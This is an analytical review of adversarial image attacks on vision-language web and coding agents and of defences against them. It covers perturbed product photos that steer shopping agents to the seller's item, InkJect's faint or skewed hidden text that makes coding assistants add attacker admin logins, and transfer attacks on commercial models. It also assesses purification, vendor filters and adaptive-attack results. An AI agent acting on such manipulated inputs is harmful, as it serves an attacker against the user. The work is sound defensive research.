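Agents are an attractive target because a third party often supplies part of the page. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) considers a seller who uploads a product picture to an honest web shop. The seller can change the picture by at most 8/255 and doesn't know where it will appear or which products will surround it.

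The attack acts on the model's attention scores, which determine how much each output word draws on each part of the screenshot. The optimisation raises the share of visual attention the seller's picture receives, averaged over positions and competing products. With five products on the page, four open models chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% when the picture was clean.

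Seip and Hein doubt that filters on the agent's actions could stop this attack, because buying a shirt is what the user asked for. They tested two prompt-based defences. A system prompt with a hierarchy of instructions lowered the attack's success rate by 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Asking the agent to reflect on its choice lowered the rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL, but by only 0.2 points on GLM-4.6V.

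JPEG compression at quality 75 did much better, cutting the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, which is close to chance (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*). The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker optimised through the compression. Seip and Hein question whether compression is practical, partly because it changes the image by far more than the attacker's budget. But that budget keeps the attack inconspicuous to people, and a defender doesn't need to hide its changes. The relevant test is whether the agent still chooses correctly on harmless pages.

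Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, report a similar attack with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item, and used only tasks in which the agent had chosen something else on the clean page. The average success rate was 91.9% on page layouts used in the optimisation. One agent, SeeAct, clicked on the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and went on to complete the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9%.

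Three existing defences for agents had little effect on this attack. Han and colleagues tailored defences to it, but these reduced its success only when they also made the agent substantially worse at harmless tasks. A third attack, in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), made shopping agents ignore a price limit about 80% of the time. According to Lin and colleagues, the pixel defences in all three studies were JPEG compression, blur and noise. Seip and Hein considered diffusion purifiers but dismissed them as untested on screens and too slow to run at every step.

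### Purifying a page at full resolution

Lin and colleagues carried out the missing test by adapting three existing purifiers to large images and comparing them with JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and Gaussian noise.

The web-shop page measures 960×540 pixels. It has a search box naming the product the user wants and five product cards, each with a 176×176 photograph, a number, a price and a rating. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, has to pick the number of the right card. The other task uses TextVQA photographs at their original size. In both tasks the agent makes a single decision rather than carrying out a whole browsing session.

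The purifiers differ in how they choose the amount of noise:

- Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds noise up to time 0.4 in the regions to which the VLM's encoder responds most strongly, and up to time 0.2 elsewhere.
- SSNI estimates a separate noise level for each input.
- DiffCAP adds noise until the embedding settles, here with a minimum time of 0.04.

The diffusion model behind all three takes images of 256×256 pixels. DC's original software shrinks the whole input to that size, which reduces the web page to about a quarter of its width and a letter 8 pixels wide to 2. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping 256×256 tiles, purified each tile at full size and blended the results.

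The table gives the clean cost, the number of percentage points of accuracy lost on harmless inputs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It covers 250 TextVQA questions and 200 web-shop pages. A purifier's output is random, so the results from several purified copies of each input were combined. The last column gives the time for one copy of a web page.

| Purifier | Clean cost, TextVQA | Clean cost, web shop | Seconds per copy |
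|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps, input squeezed | 35.7 [29.5, 42.0] | 16.5 [11.3, 22.0] | 0.29 |
| DC, 200 steps, tiles | 11.4 [7.7, 15.3] | 3.0 [−0.5, 6.5] | 45.57 |
| DC, 4 steps, tiles | 4.0 [0.5, 7.6] | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 1.05 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 [0.4, 5.5] | 2.5 [0.0, 5.5] | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 [−3.1, 1.5] | 1.0 [−1.0, 3.0] | 0.57 |

Shrinking the input caused most of the damage to text. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, scores fell by 41.5 points when the purifier processed a shrunken image, and by 5.9 points when the same purifier processed the image in tiles.

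The two rows for DC don't show directly whether the 4-step version preserves text better than the 200-step version, because they combine the purified copies differently. The 4-step version's loss of 4.0 points comes from a vote over 20 copies, while the 200-step version's loss of 11.4 points is an average over four copies scored individually. When its copies are also scored individually, the 4-step version loses 10.8 points. Voting therefore removes more than half of the loss, which suggests that much of it comes from random misreadings that differ from copy to copy.

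Voting also multiplies the running time. One purified copy of a TextVQA photograph took 1.41 seconds on an H100, a faster GPU than the A100, so 20 copies take about 28 seconds, and the VLM has to read all 20. The web-shop result needed four copies, or 4.2 seconds per page. By my count, the page needs 15 tiles and a full-HD screenshot needs 45, so the same procedure would take about 13 seconds per screenshot. That is slow enough to annoy a user watching the agent work, but probably acceptable for a purchase that runs in the background.

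DiffCAP did surprisingly well in Lin and colleagues' test, given that it lost 8.8 points on TextVQA in Fu and colleagues' own test. Lin and colleagues used tiles, a vote over eight copies and a newer VLM, and any of these could explain the improvement.

The results on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are less encouraging. Squeezing the input lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the 4-step version in tiles did. Lin and colleagues don't state the tiled version's drop on that model, but by subtraction it was about 26.5 points. Full resolution is clearly better than squeezing, but it doesn't guarantee that a VLM can still read the text.

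Even a 3-point drop in accuracy per decision could noticeably lower an agent's success rate on tasks with several decisions. The undefended agent chose correctly on 93% of harmless pages, and the agent with DC on 90%. If a task required ten correct, independent choices, the success rate would fall from 48% to 35%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

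### Protection against a wrong purchase

In the web shop, the attacker perturbed the photograph on one wrong card to make the agent choose that card. Lin and colleagues set the budget at 64/255 because websites often shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, and a perturbation has to survive that. People can see a perturbation of this size, but two annotators recognised the products in the perturbed photographs at least as well as in clean ones.

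Some of the perturbations were optimised to survive random compression at qualities from 60 to 95, rescaling, noise and blur. Others were smooth patterns that were not optimised this way. Each defence was scored on the perturbation it handled worst on each page. With no defence, the attack reached its target on 43 of 60 pages, so the agent was right on at most 28% of them.

The adaptive attacker knew the defence and optimised through it on the test page itself, for 60 steps with two random draws per step. Gradients passed through every denoising step of the purifiers, and only JPEG needed a substitute gradient (BPDA). The table gives the share of pages on which the agent chose correctly.

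| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware | Adaptive attacker | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] | 60 |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 [0.3, 6.8] | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] | 60 |
| Diffusion, fixed time 0.2 | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] | 60 |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] | 60 |
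| DC, 4 steps, more noise | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 [0.0, 5.5] | 45.0% [25.0, 65.0] | 30.0% [10.0, 50.0] | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 [−1.0, 3.0] | 25.0% [10.0, 45.0] | 10.0% [0.0, 25.0] | 20 |

DC clearly beats JPEG and Gaussian noise with a similar loss on clean pages, whether or not the attacker knows about the defence. JPEG still does worse than DC when the compression is stronger. At quality 10, it kept 68.3% against the unaware attacker and lost 7.5 points on clean pages.

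However, the unaware attacker's optimisation had covered compression, noise and blur but no diffusion purifier, so the comparison favoured DC from the start. Against Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255, the agent was still right on 95.0% to 96.7% of the same pages with JPEG or blur. The adaptive column is the fairer comparison, and DC still leads JPEG there by 49 points.

DiffCAP gave practically no protection here, probably because it added too little noise. On all 60 pages it scored 30.0% against the unaware attacker, about what the agent could have scored with no defence. If the purifiers use the schedule described earlier, DiffCAP's minimum time of 0.04 gives noise of 18 grey levels and a fixed time of 0.2 gives 75, against a perturbation of up to 64. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of the stopping rule, including one with the VLM's own encoder, and none exceeded 35%. These results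 support the concern that an embedding can settle without being correct.

SSNI had a similar problem. On the tiles covering the photograph, its estimate of the noise needed rose by only about 1% when a smooth perturbation was present. With a fixed noise level that did the same harm to clean pages, the agent was right on 75.0% of pages, compared with 56.7% for SSNI on the same 60 pages. Without DC's attention mask, the agent was right on 84.2% of attacked pages instead of 87.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Nearly all the protection came from adding the same, fairly large amount of noise everywhere.

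DiffCAP was more useful at the ordinary budget of 8/255. On 126 attacked TextVQA photographs, accuracy was 22.8% with no defence, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with DC. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9%, but it fell to 57.1% when the attacker had also prepared for qualities down to 10. In these tests, the attacker aimed only to cause a wrong answer.

Smooth perturbations were less durable than expected from JPEG's arithmetic. Those not prepared for a website's processing reached their target on 41 of 60 pages, but on only 2 after Lin and colleagues halved the photograph's size, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again. Perturbations prepared for this processing still succeeded on 31. Such preparation seems to matter more than smoothness alone.

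### No safe region to leave alone

Purifying only the parts of a page that an attacker might have changed, and leaving the text untouched, would save time but prevent hardly any errors. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, purifying only the product photographs lowered the agent's accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent depended on the photograph of the requested product. When the researchers blanked it out, accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of chance, whereas blanking out another product's photograph left it at 93.5%.

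Exempting text from purification isn't safe either, because text pixels, which a purifier damages most, are also among the most useful to an attacker. On TextVQA, an attack that changed only the letter strokes and their immediate surroundings succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while one that changed an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 5% of 21 images.

### How far to trust the adaptive results

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that DC's 57.5% accuracy under adaptive attack is an upper bound. To test whether a stronger attack would lower it, they continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by 15.0 points with the fixed noise level but by only 2.5 with DC. However, DC's accuracy on those 20 pages was 97.5% after 60 steps, far above the 57.5% in the main test. Either the pages were unusually easy to defend or the check scored fewer kinds of perturbation, so the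 small drop is only weak evidence that a stronger attack would not reduce DC's accuracy much further.

The second check raised the attacker's budget on 10 pages. DC's accuracy stayed between 70% and 75% from 8/255 to 24/255 and fell to 30% at 128/255. The fall is reassuring because it shows that the gradients help the attacker somewhat, but 10 pages are too few to conclude much more.

The version of DC with more noise looks best, at 80.8%, but it had neither check. It also reduces performance on harmless web pages more than any other tiled purifier. The second model, on which DC did so much damage to text, had no adaptive test.

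## What deployed products are known to do

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the software that handles an image before it reaches a commercial VLM, but vendors publish developer guides, security posts and system cards (safety reports that accompany new models). The documents that deal most directly with images or prompt injection are Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, *Vision* and *Coordinates and bounding boxes*; OpenAI's guide to image inputs; Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025); Microsoft's page on its Prompt Shields filter; and Amazon Web Services' *Block harmful images with content filters*. None of these mentions pixel perturbations.

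This silence leaves open whether the companies have a defence. They may keep a filter secret so that attackers can't practise against it, and a guide to image sizes is an unlikely place to announce one.

The same guides do describe defences against readable instructions and harmful pictures, and some explain how the company changes an image's size or format.

| Company | Readable instructions in images | Harmful or prohibited images | Ordinary processing |
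|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers scan screenshots during computer use | Claude does not process explicit images that break the usage policy | Shrinking, padding, format conversion, correction of orientation |
| OpenAI | Not covered in the image guide | CAPTCHAs blocked | Shrinking, depending on model and setting |
| Google | Classifiers scan emails and files; no word on images | Not covered in the security post | Developer chooses a resolution per image |
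| Microsoft | Prompt Shields scan documents; all the examples are text | Separate moderation service | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Optional filter, limited to the first 100 words | Optional filter | Not disclosed |

The third column is the least relevant to perturbed images, because a moderation filter checks what a picture shows, and a perturbed share-price chart still shows a share-price chart. But these filters are evidence that companies are willing to run a second model on images. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT's image generator describes a multimodal monitor that checks every text and image input to the generator and blocks those that break the company's content policy.

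### Resizing, padding and conversion

Vendors document resizing in detail because developers need the rules to predict costs and to convert the model's click coordinates back to their own screens. The next table applies the published rules to three images. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's current flagship model.

| Image | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra, default setting | Claude before version 4.7 | Claude 4.7 and later |
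|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, 896×896 | 768×768 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Screenshot, 1920×1080 | 1365×768 | unchanged | 1456×819 | unchanged |
| Screenshot, 3840×2160 | 1365×768 | unchanged | 1456×819 | 2576×1449 |

Resizing can weaken a perturbation, as random resizing did in Yang and colleagues' injection tests. But the vendors resize by fixed rules, so an attacker who reads them knows the final size in advance and can include the resizing in the optimisation. The newer models also leave charts and ordinary screenshots at their original size, so any accidental protection the older models got from shrinking has largely gone.

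The change also rules out image-scaling attacks at these sizes, but they remain possible with very large images. Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact size to which Claude will shrink an image, so only the scaling method is unknown. Xiao and colleagues had to search for both the size and the method for each cloud service. Developers can block attacks that rely on Anthropic's resizing by using a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them. Anthropic offers this setting to keep coordinates accurate and doesn't present it as a security measure.

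In computer use, however, where Claude operates a desktop through mouse and keyboard commands, Anthropic always rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer's program has to shrink them. Anthropic's sample code calculates the right dimensions but leaves the scaling method to the developer. Developers using the same model can therefore differ in how exposed they are to a scaling attack.

Claude also pads each image to a multiple of 28 pixels, the width of its patches. The padding goes on the bottom and right edges, so unlike random padding, it doesn't shift the picture relative to the patch grid.

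Re-encoding matters more, because JPEG compression did well against attackers who hadn't prepared for it. Anthropic mentions "format conversion" but doesn't name the format or say whether the conversion loses detail. If Claude's servers converted every upload to a medium-quality JPEG, they would disrupt many perturbations that weren't designed to survive compression, as a side effect, whereas a lossless conversion would leave them intact. OpenAI describes resizing but doesn't mention re-encoding.

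Google's current models let the developer choose a resolution for each image. Google's *Media resolution* recommends a high setting for most images and an even higher one for computer use. The older Gemini 2.0 cut larger images into tiles of 768×768 pixels, according to documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*. The token counts the developer measured didn't match that rule, so outsiders can't be sure that published preprocessing rules describe the running system.

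### Filters that look for instructions

Of the defences in these guides, Anthropic's comes closest to screening an image before the model acts on it. During computer use, classifiers scan tool results, including screenshots, for prompt injections. If they flag one, the image still reaches Claude, but the system steers it to ask the user whether the instruction came from them. A false alarm therefore leads to one question for the user instead of a failed task. The method requires someone to answer, and Anthropic lets developers opt out for systems that run without a person present.

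Anthropic doesn't explain how the classifiers work or what they were trained on, so they may or may not react to a perturbation. Even if they do, their use is limited because self-interpreting images and Seip and Hein's product pictures contain no instruction that the model could ask the user about. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images against the user's wishes, and advises developers to keep it away from sensitive data even with the classifiers on.

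In January 2025, OpenAI described a related safeguard for Operator, its browser agent at the time. OpenAI said a monitor watched the screen and paused the agent when the content looked like a prompt injection.

AWS has the most explicit filter for text inside pictures. Bedrock Guardrails, the filter service for models on Amazon's cloud, can check images for prompt attacks as well as for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. Several restrictions narrow the protection:

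- The image option is off until a developer switches it on.
- The filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. A screenshot of a news article contains more than that, and an attacker could place the instruction after a harmless paragraph.
- Image checks for prompt attacks are generally available in four cloud regions. Elsewhere a preview version covers only four categories of harmful content.
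- The developer has to tag the input to show which part the filter should examine.

AWS's own sample configuration applies the prompt-attack filter to text alone, so a developer who copies it gets no such check on images.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields screen the user's prompt and third-party documents, such as emails, for attacks. One listed category, "manipulated content", covers commands to falsify, hide or push particular information, which is close to what a self-interpreting image does. But the commands Microsoft describes are written in text, and an older overview, *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, states that the feature "scans text". Microsoft also offers an optional step called spotlighting, which re-encodes a document's text so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's words. Spotlighting has no obvious equivalent for images, and the image encoder would have to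 read the pixels anyway.

Google's account from June 2025 lists five layers around the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, in addition to training the model on attacks:

1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Gemini then blocks the whole answer, leaves out the suspicious parts or carries on.
2. Reminders around the content tell the model to stick to the user's task.
3. Gemini doesn't load images from external addresses when it displays an answer, and it removes suspicious links.
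4. Risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, can require the user's confirmation.
5. A notice tells the user when Gemini has stopped an attack.

The third layer prevents an answer from leaking private data through the address of an image that the user's browser would fetch. It does not protect Gemini from malicious images that it reads. Google gives emails and files as examples of what the classifiers check, but does not say whether the classifiers examine an image's pixels.

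Requiring confirmation before an action is the one layer that could stop an action caused by a perturbation even if nobody detects the perturbation, though it does little against a slanted answer or a plausible wrong purchase. Developers who use Anthropic's computer-use tool have to build the confirmation step themselves. Claude can return several clicks and keystrokes at once, and Anthropic advises developers to ask before each one runs, because the batch could otherwise complete the whole action.

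### What the published injection tests measure

Some vendors also publish how often prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic tested its browser agents with an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model only | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
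| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards removed 5% to 22% of the successful attacks, while the improved ones removed 80% to 86%.

Results vary between products. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment in 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's system card. A true success rate of up to about 2% would still fit that result, even if the scenarios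 are a fair sample. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A poisoned image on a web page would belong to the second group.

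These figures measure how well a model, with or without safeguards, avoids following planted instructions, not how often optimised perturbations succeed. Training a model not to follow commands in web pages might help against a perturbation that acts like a command, such as Bailey and colleagues' data-stealing image. There is little reason to expect it to help against a perturbation that makes the encoder represent a different picture, because the model then receives no command to reject.

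### DeepKeep's faint and skewed text

In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep (2026) announced InkJect, an attack on coding assistants. The attacker hides an instruction in an image in a public code repository. When a developer asks the assistant to build something using that repository as a reference, the model also reads the image. In DeepKeep's example, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the assistant also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker access to the site.

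The instructions are ordinary words in a form that filters miss. Some are white text on a white background. Others are skewed or drawn in perspective. DeepKeep says these defeated scanners based on text recognition, but the VLMs could still read them. InkJect uses no optimisation, so it doesn't show how the products respond to computed perturbations.

Very faint letters can be as small a change as a typical perturbation. Letters two grey levels darker than their background fit easily within a budget of 8/255. JPEG compression at quality 75 would keep a stroke thick enough to cover a whole 8×8 block, because a difference of two levels shifts the block's average coefficient by 16, which is two rounding steps. Skewed text at normal contrast would survive both compression and purification. A filter might detect text better if it increased the contrast first, or if it asked the same VLM to transcribe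 the image.

DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It says success rates varied between them, but its announcement contains no rates or number of trials. The company sells protection for multimodal AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It says hardly more than one academic paper deals with this kind of attack, which understates the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues cite demonstrations from 2023 in which people hid prompts in images using a nearly invisible shade. DeepKeep says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports no reply from either.

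The announcement is still plausible evidence that some text filters are worse at reading than the models they protect. It can't show whether Anthropic's screenshot classifiers would have caught the text, because the example involves a coding assistant and Anthropic describes those classifiers as part of computer use.

### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Tests of optimised images on commercial products provide some indirect evidence about hidden preprocessing. When their self-interpreting images failed on GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues gave unknown preprocessing as one possible explanation. On its own, this might suggest that OpenAI was cleaning the images.

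Other attacks make that explanation less likely. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li, Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues published M-Attack, which makes a model describe a different picture from the one that people see. At each step, the attack takes a random crop of the image, enlarges it, and changes the pixels so that several public encoders represent the crop more like a chosen target picture. Li and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the description sufficiently similar to a description of the target. In 2026 the same group reported results for a second version on newer models:

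| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |

GPT-4o therefore resisted one kind of perturbed image but was fooled by another with half the perturbation budget. The difference between the attacks explains this better than a purifier would. Zhang and colleagues optimised their images through the whole of MiniGPT-4, including its language model, to produce a particular tone. M-Attack only has to make one image resemble another, and it uses several encoders at once so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one. A purifier as strong as DiffPure or CoDefend should have made M-Attack succeed much less often, since both stopped every targeted transfer attack on open models in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

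The high rates suggest that the interfaces to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no strong purifier when the researchers tested them. But M-Attack's images may survive purification better than the ones Zhu and colleagues tried. Consumer apps could also process images differently from these interfaces, and newer models may have defences that these lacked. Such tests also would not reveal a detector that recorded suspicious images without changing the answer.

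Attacks succeed much less often against Claude, which may be because of a defence or because its encoder differs more from the public ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the two explanations. A better attack raised the success rate from 8% to 30%, so at least part of the resistance was due to the earlier attack's limitations.

M-Attack's success rate measures how often a model describes the wrong scene. It doesn't measure whether an attacker can get a more specific response, such as making an assistant send an email, or praise the share while still describing a chart correctly. The evidence for such precise control comes mainly from open models whose gradients the attacker could compute. Changing what a model recognises in an image could still be enough where the decision depends on identifying an object, as in the web shop where the agent has to find the requested product.

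### Reasons against purifying, and for it

No vendor explains in these guides why it does or doesn't purify images. There is evidence for each of the following considerations, but their influence on companies' decisions is inferred.

Lost detail is the best-supported reason a vendor might have for not purifying images. Anthropic warns developers that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, particularly after several passes. OpenAI recommends keeping an image's original detail for text recognition, small objects and computer use. Both companies are giving advice about image quality, not rejecting a security measure. But in Fu and colleagues' tests, a purification step made LLaVA much worse at reading text. A vendor that has just stopped shrinking screenshots so that its model can read them would presumably hesitate to add such a step.

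Purifying images adds delay and cost. Anthropic already lists slowness as a limitation of computer use. DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per photograph, so purifying 25 images per second, the default limit for AWS's image filter, would keep about 28 data-centre GPUs busy. That expense is real but hardly prohibitive for companies that run large VLMs, and OpenAI's monitor for image generation shows that an extra model in the pipeline can be acceptable.

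The weak results against adaptive attackers may also discourage companies from deploying purification. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell each time somebody corrected the gradients used to attack it. This objection is weaker for a commercial assistant with a secret purifier, because its attackers would have to rely on transfer attacks.

Attackers also have easier options than perturbing an image. Planting readable text requires no GPU and no knowledge of the encoder, and today's models read well enough to follow it. That ability is fairly new. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden text didn't work on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA or InstructBLIP because those models couldn't read even black words on a white background. Single injection attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against an unprotected Claude Opus 4.6 agent, so a company could reasonably work on blocking planted instructions first. But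 as those defenses improve, perturbations become relatively more attractive to attackers. If text injection against browser agents really does succeed close to 0% of the time for Claude Opus 5, the existence of easier attacks is a much weaker reason to put off defending that product against perturbations.

Purifying images is most justified where none of a vendor's other published defences would catch the attack. For example, a perturbed product photograph contains no words for a classifier to find, triggers no forbidden tool, and leads to a confirmation request that looks normal. One such picture can affect every agent that visits the shop. To address this without purifying everything its model reads, a vendor could have the agent choose again from a purified copy of the page just before a payment. If the two choices differed, the agent would ask the user. It could still read prices from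 the original screenshot, and a delay of several seconds would matter less at that point than at every step.
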